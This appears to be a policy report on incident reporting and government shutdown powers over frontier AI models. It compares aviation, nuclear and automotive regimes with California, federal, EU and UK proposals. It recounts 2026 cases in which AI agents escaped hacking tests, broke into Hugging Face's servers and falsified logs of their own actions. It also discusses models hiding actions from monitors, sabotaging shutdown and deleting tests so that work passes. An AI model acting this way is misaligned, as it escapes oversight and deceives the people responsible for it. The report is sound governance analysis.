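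CIRCIA gives companies a well-designed incentive to report incidents, because they have more protection if they report than if they wait for the government to find out. Courts cannot admit a company's report as evidence, and regulators generally cannot base an enforcement action on information they have only because the company reported it. If a company stays silent, CISA can subpoena the information and pass it to prosecutors or regulators, who may use it.

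State laws on data breaches provide some of the few measurements of whether a reporting duty changes behavior. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari, who found that requiring companies to notify state attorneys general of breaches cut consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints fell by 13.1%. AI developers' lawyers would probably read exclusions just as closely.

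Companies also face overlapping reporting duties. Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal cyber reporting requirements across 22 agencies. AI reporting is heading the same way, with three states, the EU and perhaps Congress each requiring a report. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a better model. It takes a single report of an incident, such as a chemical spill or rail accident, and sends it to the agencies that need it. A shared portal for the three state AI laws would be easy to build, since the laws require nearly the same facts.

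### Automated driving

Since June 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes on public roads if an automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The company does not have to decide whether its system caused the crash. NHTSA originally required reports of the most serious crashes within one day, but extended the deadline to five days in 2025.

This trigger avoids a long-running argument between car makers and regulators. Under NHTSA's separate rules on safety defects, it was unclear which documents companies had to hand over. According to research that Wei and Heim describe, manufacturers denied that defects existed, answered questions in confusing language and maintained that problems were unrelated to safety. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the problem it had denied. Companies have much less room to dispute whether a crash happened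 with the system on than whether a defect is related to safety. The equivalent trigger for AI would be any unauthorized access to someone else's computer by a developer's agent, whoever was to blame.

#### Cruise's missing detail

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, left out the most important fact about a crash even though the trigger for reporting it was clear. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but omitted the dragging, which its staff already knew about.

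Cruise showed officials a video in some meetings. According to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that the company hired to investigate, employees meant the video to show the dragging, but a poor internet connection interrupted it and they did not mention the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

Much later, Cruise paid fines of $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November 2024 it admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. A month later General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

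The three fines add up to about $2.1 million, which is small for a company of Cruise's size. Losing the permits was far worse, because Cruise could not run driverless cars in California without them. No American regulator has the same power over an AI developer, which needs no permit to train a frontier model or test it internally. Enforcing incident reporting in AI therefore has to rely more on fines for failing to report.

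SB 53 leaves room for the same kind of omission, because it asks for a "short and plain statement" of the incident. "Our vehicle struck a pedestrian after another car hit her" would have fit that description of the crash, and a regulator reading it would have thought the car had behaved about as well as a human driver could.

### What AI regulators could copy

The case for collecting near misses is strong in every industry with good data. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Collecting only the worst cases would have missed nearly all of the evidence about what was going wrong. The proportions for AI could be very different, but none of the known escapes of 2026 physically injured anyone, which fits the pattern so far.

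The list of observable events that LawAI recommends for SB 53 resembles those used in aviation and nuclear power. LawAI would add a duty to report near misses and any other incident the developer considered important for public safety, public health or national security. That duty is vaguer, and a company could comply while reporting little if it judged few incidents important, so SB 53 should rely mainly on the list.

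Reports help most when they reach other companies, as the TWA crash showed. SB 53 does not authorize Cal OES to warn other developers exposed to the same failure. LawAI proposes letting it send them confidential alerts. Anthropic began searching its old test runs only after OpenAI's first public account of the Hugging Face breach. An alert in June about agents getting online during a hacking test might have prompted that search a month earlier.

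#### Keeping learning apart from punishment

People report their mistakes more freely to someone who cannot punish them, but a regulator needs to be able to punish companies that cause harm. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems serve both purposes, and they suggest running separate ones. Aviation does this by requiring an airline to tell the NTSB about a crash, whatever the consequences, while letting a pilot who nearly caused one tell NASA in confidence.

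California only partly separates incident reporting from enforcement. Cal OES receives the reports and the attorney general enforces the law, but Cal OES can pass reports to the attorney general. This arrangement suits serious incidents but works poorly for an engineer who wants to report that their own configuration error briefly let an agent get online. A confidential channel for such reports would need a host with no enforcement role. At the federal level, CAISI is a natural candidate because it already evaluates frontier models and does not regulate their developers.

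#### Independent investigators

LawAI wants Cal OES to be able to compel records and testimony, direct a developer to investigate particular questions, examine the developer's systems with outside experts, and publish its findings. California would then have most of the powers that the NTSB and the NRC have. These powers don't quite fit the aviation model, because aviation investigators have no part in enforcement. If Cal OES handed everything it learned to the attorney general, companies would treat its investigators like prosecutors. The legislature could address this by letting Cal OES publish its findings while requiring the attorney general to obtain evidence separately.

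### Where the comparison breaks down

NASA can keep pilots who report incidents anonymous because so many of them file reports. Airline and air taxi pilots alone sent it 4,695 in February 2026. Frontier AI has only about five leading developers, so even with names removed, a report about AI agents attacking a code repository would identify the company and perhaps the team. Confidentiality would therefore depend more on a legal ban on using the report than on anonymity.

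An attempt to copy NASA's system has already failed in the railroad industry, which has far more companies than frontier AI. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar program for near misses, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some left because they thought it was ineffective, according to Wei and Heim. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to take part, because developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Some of aviation's voluntary programs also rely on labor unions, which hardly exist in AI. The FAA's close working relationship with airlines helped its programs succeed, but a similar relationship in AI could give a few powerful companies too much influence over their regulator.

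Because there are few frontier AI developers, an agency would expect only dozens of reports a year and could question the company about each one, which NASA could not do with 132,000. The nuclear approach, with mandatory reports and detailed follow-up, therefore suits frontier AI better than a mass voluntary system.

Models also change much faster than aircraft or reactors. A lesson about a valve can stay useful for as long as plants use that valve, possibly decades. If the 60-day deadline had applied to the Hugging Face breach, counted from July 20, the full report would have been due on September 18. By then a developer may already be testing the next model, with different capabilities and behavior. Wei and Heim add that a model's unsafe behavior is probabilistic and harder to remove than a security flaw, which engineers can patch. Reports should concentrate on how to isolate a test, who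 can stop it and who reads the alerts, because those lessons should last longer than lessons about a particular model.

The AI industry also has no agreed list of the ways models fail, whereas nuclear operators identify failed parts with standard industry codes. Wei and Heim found no consensus on how to classify AI incidents, investigate them or check whether a fix has worked, and they do not settle on a definition of an AI incident themselves. Harm from general-purpose models can appear in any industry, so a hospital, a bank and a software repository may each hold part of the evidence. Wei and Heim compare this with pesticides, where farm workers, doctors, poison control centers and several agencies contribute to the reporting system. A form designed for AI developers will miss much of what people outside those companies know.

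Companies concealed information in the Davis-Besse and Cruise cases, but in AI incidents the system itself may also conceal it, which is new. A flight recorder does not alter its own data, but OpenAI's agents tampered with the logs of their actions. Someone investigating an AI incident therefore cannot rely on the developer's records the way a crash investigator relies on wreckage, and has to check them against evidence the agents could not reach, such as a victim's server logs. This is why Hugging Face's records helped establish what happened in July. If an attack stayed inside the developer's own network, there might be no such independent record.

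### A safe harbor for developers that report

A safe harbor is a promise not to punish someone who reports. Fear of legal liability is one of the main reasons people and companies give for not reporting incidents. In one survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports. AI companies may react similarly, especially those already facing many lawsuits.

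LawAI suggests that the EU could follow aviation and protect developers from sanctions when they report incidents. It also describes a milder version that needs no new law, in which the AI Office would announce that it will treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and will concentrate on monitoring them instead of fining them. Either would be most useful for unreleased models. If the AI Act does not cover those models, the office cannot demand reports, but it can still give companies a reason to send them.

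The waiver for pilots is an imperfect precedent because it protects individuals. A closer equivalent is the FAA's policy for companies (FAA, 2009), which waives civil penalties when airlines and manufacturers disclose their own violations. The FAA argued that penalties are meant to get companies to follow the rules, and that an incentive to find and correct violations can do this too.

The danger is that a company treats a report as the price of permission. It could keep running tests in a badly isolated environment, report each escape and face no consequences. The conditions on the pilots' waiver would prevent much of this if legislators copied them along with the protection. They would have applied to the 2026 incidents in different ways:

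- **Anthropic's break-ins.** The company blamed a misunderstanding about internet access, found three incidents by July 24 and made them public on July 30. That is inside a 10-day limit counted from discovery. It is less clearly inside one that runs from when the company should have known, because the evidence had been in its records since April.
- **The Australian health portal.** OpenAI found the intrusion in mid-August and told Services Australia on September 10. It would have missed the deadline.
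- **The Hugging Face breach.** This did real damage to another company, so it is closer to an accident than to a near miss. The pilots' waiver excludes accidents.

On these facts, an aviation-style safe harbor would have given OpenAI little protection for its two best-known cases, but it would have rewarded an early report about the agents that got online in May, when a report could have done the most good.

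A safe harbor for AI should also leave victims free to sue, and should lapse if the company's report is false or leaves out something important. A rule that rewarded only promptness would have protected Cruise, which reported on time. Khan points out that even OpenAI's proposal for a federal law includes liability for severe harms "with no blanket safe harbor", though it does not specify how that liability would work.

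A waiver of fines would offer companies less in California than it does in aviation, because SB 53 punishes failures such as not reporting an incident or not following a published safety framework, rather than a model's escape itself. A developer that reports an escape may reveal that it broke its own framework, and a waiver could cover that. But its bigger worries are probably lawsuits, investigations by other governments and bad publicity. Limits on using reports in court, like those in CIRCIA, would address the lawsuits. California cannot bind foreign regulators, and no law can guarantee that customers will overlook an escape.

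## Who could order a shutdown, and on what grounds

Bills differ on whether they would require a shutdown capability, create a power to issue emergency orders, or do both. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required only the capability. Of the two federal bills introduced in July 2026, one would do both, and the other would mainly create the power to issue orders.

### California's first attempt

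An early version of SB 1047, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), required developers to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before they started training a covered model. The timing mattered because a model can misbehave during training, before anyone outside the company uses it. In the bill's final text, a full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control, so it did not cover copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. Developers also had to write down when they would shut a model down and consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure.

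No state agency could have ordered a shutdown under SB 1047. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, but that is slower than an agency order and requires proving that the developer broke the law, and a model can be dangerous even if its developer has followed every rule.

When legislators wrote SB 53 the next year, they considered a much weaker clause. Amendments proposed in July 2025 would have made developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control during a critical incident. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that this was "a disclosure requirement only" and did not require developers to have that ability. A developer could have complied by disclosing that it had no way to shut its model down. Even that would have been useful to customers and officials, but the final law dropped the clause. Under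 SB 53, large developers must describe how they respond to critical safety incidents, but they can decide whether the response includes a shutdown.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. It combines the duty and the power. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA, would have to require covered companies to be able to do four things:

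- stop a model from running;
- cut off all of its users;
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use;
- shut the model down.

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version.

The power to give orders begins once the Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill defines four kinds:

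- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a model down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- a model hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

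Only the second kind requires any harm, and its damage threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 53. The fourth is extremely broad. If a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug and the agent deletes the test that revealed it, the agent has arguably pursued an unintended goal. The bill gives more serious examples, such as a model disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or obtaining its own weights, but these do not narrow the definition because the bill introduces them with the word "including". The main protection against an excessive order is that the action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which in the coding agent's case might mean no order at all.

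A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn users and operators as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or some other forensic review.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order.

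The bill sets no end date for an order. It also does not require the Secretary to say what the developer must fix, or to lift the order once the problem is fixed. This is a serious flaw but easy to correct. A developer that repaired the fault on day 70 would already have missed the deadline for challenging the original order in court. It could ask the Secretary to lift the order, and perhaps sue under general administrative law if the Secretary refused, but the bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to answer.

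### Whether the Hugging Face breach would have counted

A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill's text is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so its drafters probably did not consider that participants might leave a test.

The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that uses adversarial methods to find a system's flaws and risks in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions. OpenAI's hacking exercises plausibly fit that definition while the agents stayed inside them. The exercises no longer fit it once the agents were on Hugging Face's production servers, which were real systems that OpenAI did not control.

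"Other structured testing" is harder to rule out because the bill does not define it. The more sensible reading excludes what agents do within the exercise and includes what they do after leaving it, since "other" suggests testing of a similar kind, which would also take place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could argue that the run was still a structured test during the attack because the agents had assigned tasks and an automated scorer had yet to receive their answers. But under that reading, if an agent escaped from a test and switched off equipment in a hospital, the Secretary could not order the developer to stop it until the test was over.

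On that reading, the breach was a covered incident on two grounds, even though the damage was limited. The agents falsified logs of their own actions, which is concealment from a monitoring mechanism, and they pursued a goal that OpenAI had not given them.

It is less clear that an order would have helped. The bill has the same 15-day deadline as SB 53, so OpenAI's report would have been due on August 4, six days after it shut down the last known version of the research model. An order at that point could only have stopped OpenAI from restarting the model.

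An order after the server takeover on July 5 might have done more, because OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7. The Secretary would have had to learn of the takeover, decide that it was a covered incident and issue an order within two days, long before the company's report was due. If the agents' unauthorized internet access in late May was a covered incident, a proportionate order in mid-June could have paused the hacking tests until OpenAI had isolated them properly. That was the best opportunity to use the power, although the failure looked minor at the time.

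The Secretary has to wait for a covered incident, and so cannot act on some dangers even when the government understands them well. For example, if a developer's own tests showed that a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, and the company decided to release the model anyway, the bill would not let the Secretary block the release. There would have been no covered incident, because the model did only what its developer intended, and only in a test.

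### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on the same day, would let the government act before an incident occurs. Section 8 would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

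An order could cover a whole model or only certain users, purposes or means of access, and it could apply only while particular safeguards are missing. For example, the Secretary could let a developer keep using a model internally but forbid hacking tests on machines that can reach the internet. Unless the order specifies otherwise, it also applies to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on the model's outputs, so a developer could not escape it by fine-tuning and renaming the model.

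The bill would license private organizations to assess the largest developers. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. This would give the government a source of information about dangers other than the developer's own incident reports.

#### From a provisional order to a final one

The Secretary could start by issuing a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent to wait.

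A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If the developer asks on day 10, the decision is due by day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order. A developer can shorten the provisional order by asking sooner. If it asks on day 1, the decision is due by day 31, and the provisional order expires a week after the decision, by day 38.

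A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis. It lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times but must make a new finding each time. A provisional order followed by one final order could keep a model offline for up to 135 days. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the risk has passed. If the developer applies to have the order lifted, the Secretary has 14 days to answer.

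Official delay has opposite effects under the two bills. If the Secretary ignores an appeal under the AI Kill Switch Act, the order stays in place. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order lapses if the Secretary misses the deadline for a final order, and the Secretary cannot issue another provisional order on the same facts. The FRONTIER Act's rule is much fairer to developers, but it could put a dangerous model back in service because an understaffed department missed the deadline.

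| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Grounds | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Possible before an incident | No | Yes |
| Training | Not mentioned | Included |
| Internal use | Probably included if the company also sells access to its models | Included |
| How long it lasts | No limit | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 |
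| Court review | Available from the start, within 60 days | Only after a final order, except for some constitutional claims |
| Duty to maintain a shutdown capability | Yes | No express duty |
| Official check that the company complied | Required | Not required |

#### How high the bar is

The FRONTIER Act takes its definition of catastrophic risk largely from SB 53, including the thresholds for casualties and damage and the three kinds of conduct covered: weapons assistance, an unsupervised cyberattack or crime, and an escape from control. If a hospital program built on a frontier model miscalculated drug doses for hundreds of patients, section 8 would probably not apply, because the error is not one of those three kinds of conduct.

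*Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, observes that the government would learn of many incidents but could act only on large ones. The bill would require developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even a harmless one. The Secretary could receive ten such reports about the same model and still have no power to restrict it unless the incidents together amounted to a catastrophic risk.

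The word "imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a risk can be present even if the harm is years away. Read literally, the definition would allow an order against any model that currently poses a material risk of mass casualties. Several developers have safety frameworks because they think future models might pose such a risk. A court would probably give "imminent" some of its ordinary meaning, since Congress would otherwise have had no reason to use the word, but no court could consider the point until the Secretary had issued a final order.

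Whether the Hugging Face breach would have justified a shutdown order depends on the date. On July 12, hundreds of agents were attacking a platform that many companies rely on for models and datasets. An official who knew this could reasonably have feared that the agents would tamper with files that thousands of organizations download, and the attack involved two of the three kinds of conduct on the list. Those facts would probably have been enough for a provisional order. By July 23, OpenAI believed it had shut down all the models in that family, and Hugging Face had found no sign of tampering with its public files. A finding of imminent risk would then have been much harder to defend, although the Secretary could still have argued that restarting the model without better isolation would bring the risk back.

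On July 12, however, nobody in government or OpenAI's leadership knew about the attack. The FRONTIER Act allows earlier action, but that advantage is small if nobody notices the danger in time.

Neither federal bill had become law by December 2026. If Congress passed both as written, they would conflict. Under section 8 of one bill, federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through that section, unless another law authorizing such action expressly referred to it. The AI Kill Switch Act does not refer to section 8, but one added sentence would resolve the conflict.

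### Europe and Britain

Article 93 of the AI Act already lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw the model from the market or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". This is formally a request, but the Commission can fine a company that does not comply. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make any resulting safety commitments legally binding.

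Article 93 gives the Commission power over the European market, so it works best against models that people in Europe can buy or use. It does not clearly let the Commission stop a company in San Francisco from running a model on its own servers for its own research. After the Hugging Face breach, the Commission might have been able to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released. It could not have withdrawn the research model behind most of the attack, because that model was not on the market.

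The article also sets no emergency timetable and has no equivalent of a provisional order that takes effect at once and expires after a fixed period. The procedure seems better suited to a model that has become too risky to sell than to an attack that lasts only a few days.

The British proposal was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025 to extend cybersecurity regulation to more organizations, including large data centers. As introduced, the bill already let ministers give directions to regulated organizations on national security grounds. A shutdown power that worked through data centers could stop a foreign company's model only if it ran on servers in Britain, so British customers could still use a model hosted in Virginia over the internet.

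### California's second attempt

In Executive Order N-9-26, signed on September 18, 2026, California Governor Newsom asked the Government Operations Agency for recommendations on requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models. An independent verification organization would continually check that the switch worked. Kuang (2026) points out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that this proposal revived part of a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The order did not require a switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). It also did not specify who could order a company to use one.

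Jason Goldman, one of four outside experts advising the agency, counted whether a model can be "reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in AI safety governance (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). The agency's November recommendations, which go further than the question Newsom had asked, call for verified shutdown protocols and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California. A separate recommendation would let the state place a standing cap on the use of AI to design more powerful AI, even without an emergency.

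Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the shutdown power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. This makes the power much narrower than the one in either federal bill and much harder to abuse, since a company could avoid an order by acting on its own. It also fits the events of June and July 2026 poorly, because OpenAI's staff had not recognized the danger from its agents and so never refused to stop them. A law could cover such cases by treating failure to contain a system within a few hours of an official warning as a refusal.

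Many leading developers have their headquarters in California, so the state could easily serve a shutdown order on them. A company that complied would usually be shutting the model down for customers in Texas and Germany too, and developers could argue in court that one state may not regulate commerce everywhere.

The FRONTIER Act would not clearly prevent California from creating this power. Its preemption clause covers outside audits but does not mention shutdown orders, and the clause making section 8 the sole way to restrict a model binds only federal officials. California might therefore keep the power to order a shutdown but lose the requirement that outside assessors verify the switch. Courts might still strike down a state order that directly conflicted with a federal decision.

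As of December 2026, a Californian power to order shutdowns is still a recommendation. Lost Coast Outpost reports that Governor-elect Becerra has promised to work with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law", but the legislature has not passed a bill to do so.

### The case for an order power

A company that turns off its main product starts losing money immediately, while much of the harm from leaving it on may fall on other people. Its managers therefore have a reason to wait for more evidence. They may also worry that customers will switch permanently to a competitor. An official with no share in the revenue can weigh the danger differently.

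The events of 2026 give this argument some support. OpenAI's responders let a run continue after the June 27 alert, and the company resumed hacking evaluations within two days of discovering the server takeover. Both decisions favored finishing the work and look bad in hindsight. But no developer is known to have refused that year to stop a model that it knew was attacking someone. OpenAI paused the model that had posted to GitHub, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations when it began its search. The power to order a shutdown is therefore mostly insurance against a refusal that has not yet happened. A single refusal could do enough harm to justify that power, especially if a future model earns so much that stopping it for a week would threaten the company's survival.

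A clear statute could also protect developers. In an emergency, a government without a suitable law is likely to fall back on laws written for trade, procurement or national emergencies, and a company may have little idea what officials have to prove under those laws or how long a restriction can last. The FRONTIER Act at least requires written reasons, sets time limits and makes orders that bypass its procedure unenforceable, including orders from the President.

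### Political misuse

The most serious objection is that an administration could use the power to punish a company it dislikes. Both federal bills give the final decision to a member of the President's cabinet. The Secretary of Commerce would have to consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security, but the FRONTIER Act specifies that the Under Secretary does not have to agree.

This is a realistic worry. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department responded by labeling the company a supply-chain risk. In a similar dispute, an administration could use a shutdown order, or the threat of one, to pressure the company. A threat might leave no public record, because if the company gave in quietly, the order would never be issued.

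The AI Kill Switch Act is the easier of the two to misuse because its grounds are broad. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems in 2026, and any large developer probably has a record of a model pursuing an unintended goal. If nearly every company has had a covered incident, the Secretary can choose which of them to act against. Proportionality would limit the order's severity, but a court would need time to decide what was proportionate.

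The bill also requires companies to be able to suspend accounts that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, or of a violation of the law or the company's terms of service. After a covered incident, an order could include such suspensions, and the bill does not require the accounts to have any connection to the incident. An official could argue that a proportionate response included cutting off a journalist or an activist group whose use of the model broke a minor rule. Courts would probably reject this argument, but legislators could rule it out by adding a few words to the bill.

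The FRONTIER Act has higher grounds and better procedures, but they leave three openings:

- **Technical assessments.** The Secretary must prepare one before making a finding, but only by applying methods that the Secretary has already published. A Secretary who publishes no methods does not have to prepare an assessment.
- **Provisional orders.** No court can review one before a final order exists. If the Secretary lets a provisional order expire after 45 days, a court may never rule on whether it was lawful. The bill preserves claims that section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional, but it is less clear that this covers a claim that one particular order was retaliation.
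- **Secrecy.** The Secretary must publish final orders but not provisional ones. Congress would receive a copy within three days, so the order would not be completely hidden, though a committee led by the President's own party might not object.

The claim to be the exclusive means of restricting a model gives companies partial protection, because it covers only actions based on imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still act against a company on other grounds, as the Defense Department did.

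State officials have political interests too. Newsom attacked President Trump's AI policy when he released his agencies' recommendations, and Lost Coast Outpost notes that he is widely expected to run for president. If the shutdown power moved from the federal government to California, state officials could still be tempted to misuse it.

These problems are reasons to draft the law more tightly, more than reasons to abandon the idea. A law could let an official impose a pause of a few days on modest evidence and require a judge's approval for anything longer. It could require the agreement of a technical body such as CAISI. A judge with 72 hours to decide will sometimes be wrong, but has less to gain from the result than a cabinet member does.

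### Mistakes and disruption

Officials may also order a shutdown in good faith and be wrong. Early evidence about AI incidents has been poor. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, it did not know whose model was responsible, so officials would not have known which company to send an order to. Researchers took four months to connect OpenAI's agents to the attack on RubyGems. An official under pressure to act might name the wrong developer, or the wrong model from the right developer. In July, an order against GPT-5.6 Sol alone would have disrupted OpenAI's customers while leaving most of the attackers running.

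Shutting down a widely used model could hurt people. Hospitals, banks and power companies increasingly build services on a few models, and a sudden shutdown could break many of those services at once. Defenders may also depend on the same model as the attackers. Hugging Face caught the July intrusion with AI-assisted monitoring. If a system like that ran on the model an official shut down, the victim would lose its monitoring during the attack.

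The AI Kill Switch Act deals more directly with the risk that a shutdown itself causes harm. When writing the rules on shutdown capability, the Secretary would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and could require companies to prepare backups. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary exempt particular users or purposes, so an order could leave hospitals connected, but section 8 does not require the Secretary to weigh the harm a shutdown would cause. It should, because whether an order is good may depend on who is exempt.

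A broad power to order shutdowns may also discourage companies from reporting. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the same event that a company must report also allows the government to shut down its model. A lawyer deciding whether an ambiguous log entry shows a "loss-of-control scenario" would know that calling it one gives the Secretary power over the company's main product, with no end date. The FRONTIER Act separates reporting from shutdown by requiring reports of incidents that would not justify an order. This makes honest reporting less risky for companies, and officials will usually need those reports to stop the next attack in time.

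## Whether a shutdown could be carried out and verified

A developer can usually cut off customers' access to a model within hours. Stopping every running copy may take days, and proving that no copy remains may be impossible. An order to "shut down" a model therefore has to specify which of these it requires.

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic had to cut off customers at short notice after the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5, a public model, and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards offered to selected organizations. According to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes. The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).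 At 9:26 p.m., Amazon Web Services, which resells the models, announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions (Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026). None of these accounts gives the time of the last successful request, which an inspector would need to know.

The directive covered only foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). A developer can limit a shutdown to the users an order covers only if it has already built controls that can separate them from other users.

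### What "off" can mean

A model runs when servers load its weights and use them to answer requests, which is called inference. Different people control the accounts, the servers and the weight files, so each way of turning a model off depends on different people.

| Action | Who must act | What can keep running | How an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | The developer, or the cloud provider that sold the access | Every other account, including others the same person or agent holds | Requests from the account fail, and logs show none after the cutoff |
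| Cut off all users | The developer and every company that resells the model | The developer's internal use, and training | Test requests from outside accounts fail in every region |
| Stop the model from running | Whoever controls each server, including customers with their own copies | Training, and programs that agents have already started elsewhere | Server records and chip activity match the developer's list |
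| Halt training | The developer, or the cloud provider that supplies the chips | Every version saved before the halt | The chips are idle or doing other work, and no new versions appear |
| Secure every copy of the weights | Everyone who holds a copy or a backup | Copies that nobody has listed | An inventory, access logs and control of the encryption keys |

Suspending an account does the least collateral damage. Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, reports that MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, session or agent, or a whole company account, and block the credentials the agent needs. Blocking credentials works only for those the operator knows about, and an agent may have obtained others.

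Cutting off all users would not have stopped the main research model in the attack on Hugging Face, because that model had no outside users. OpenAI had to stop the model from running, and it found the last running version ten days after the July 19 alert.

Halting training leaves the saved versions of a model intact, and each can still be run. A company may also halt only some of its training. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on new models for two weeks. It then kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller-scale training continued, according to The Stack. An inspector checking a halt would need a list of every run and the terms that applied to it.

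A developer can secure a model's weights without deleting them. OpenAI said in July that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research model (Fortune, 2026). An encrypted file is useless without its key, so an inspector would need to find out who holds the key and whether any unencrypted backups exist.

### One order, several organizations

Suppose an American developer is ordered to stop a model completely. The developer serves the model from its own data center and through two cloud providers, with servers in Virginia, Ireland and Singapore. Its engineers use the model as a coding agent. A hospital uses another company's software, which sends patient records to the model to be summarized. A bank runs a licensed copy on its own servers to screen payments for fraud.

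The developer should start by cutting its agents' access to outside systems, because the agents can do more damage while staff shut down servers one by one. Perez points out that a model only produces output, and a conventional program has to turn that output into an action, such as sending an email. The developer can therefore stop the action, whatever the model produces, by revoking that program's passwords or cutting its connection.

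By 1 p.m., the developer and both cloud providers have disabled their customers' accounts. The hospital's software begins to show errors. The developer's customer is the software company, so the developer may not know that the hospital uses its model and may be unable to warn it directly.

By 3 p.m., staff have shut down the internal coding agents and stopped the model on every server the developer owns or rents. They still have to find and cancel any tasks the agents had scheduled. The bank's copy is also still running. The license may entitle the developer to demand that the bank turn it off, but only the bank can do so, and the bank would then need another way to screen payments.

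An inspector can check customer access from outside by sending requests from ordinary accounts in all three regions. To check the servers, the inspector needs records that the developer does not control. If the developer reports stopping the model on 4,000 rented servers, but the cloud providers' records show that it was renting 4,060 at noon, the inspector has to find out whether the other 60 were running the model or something unrelated. The inspector also has to visit the bank or get reliable data from its servers.

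These checks can confirm that every known copy has stopped, but an unlisted copy could still exist, such as one that an engineer saved for an experiment and forgot.

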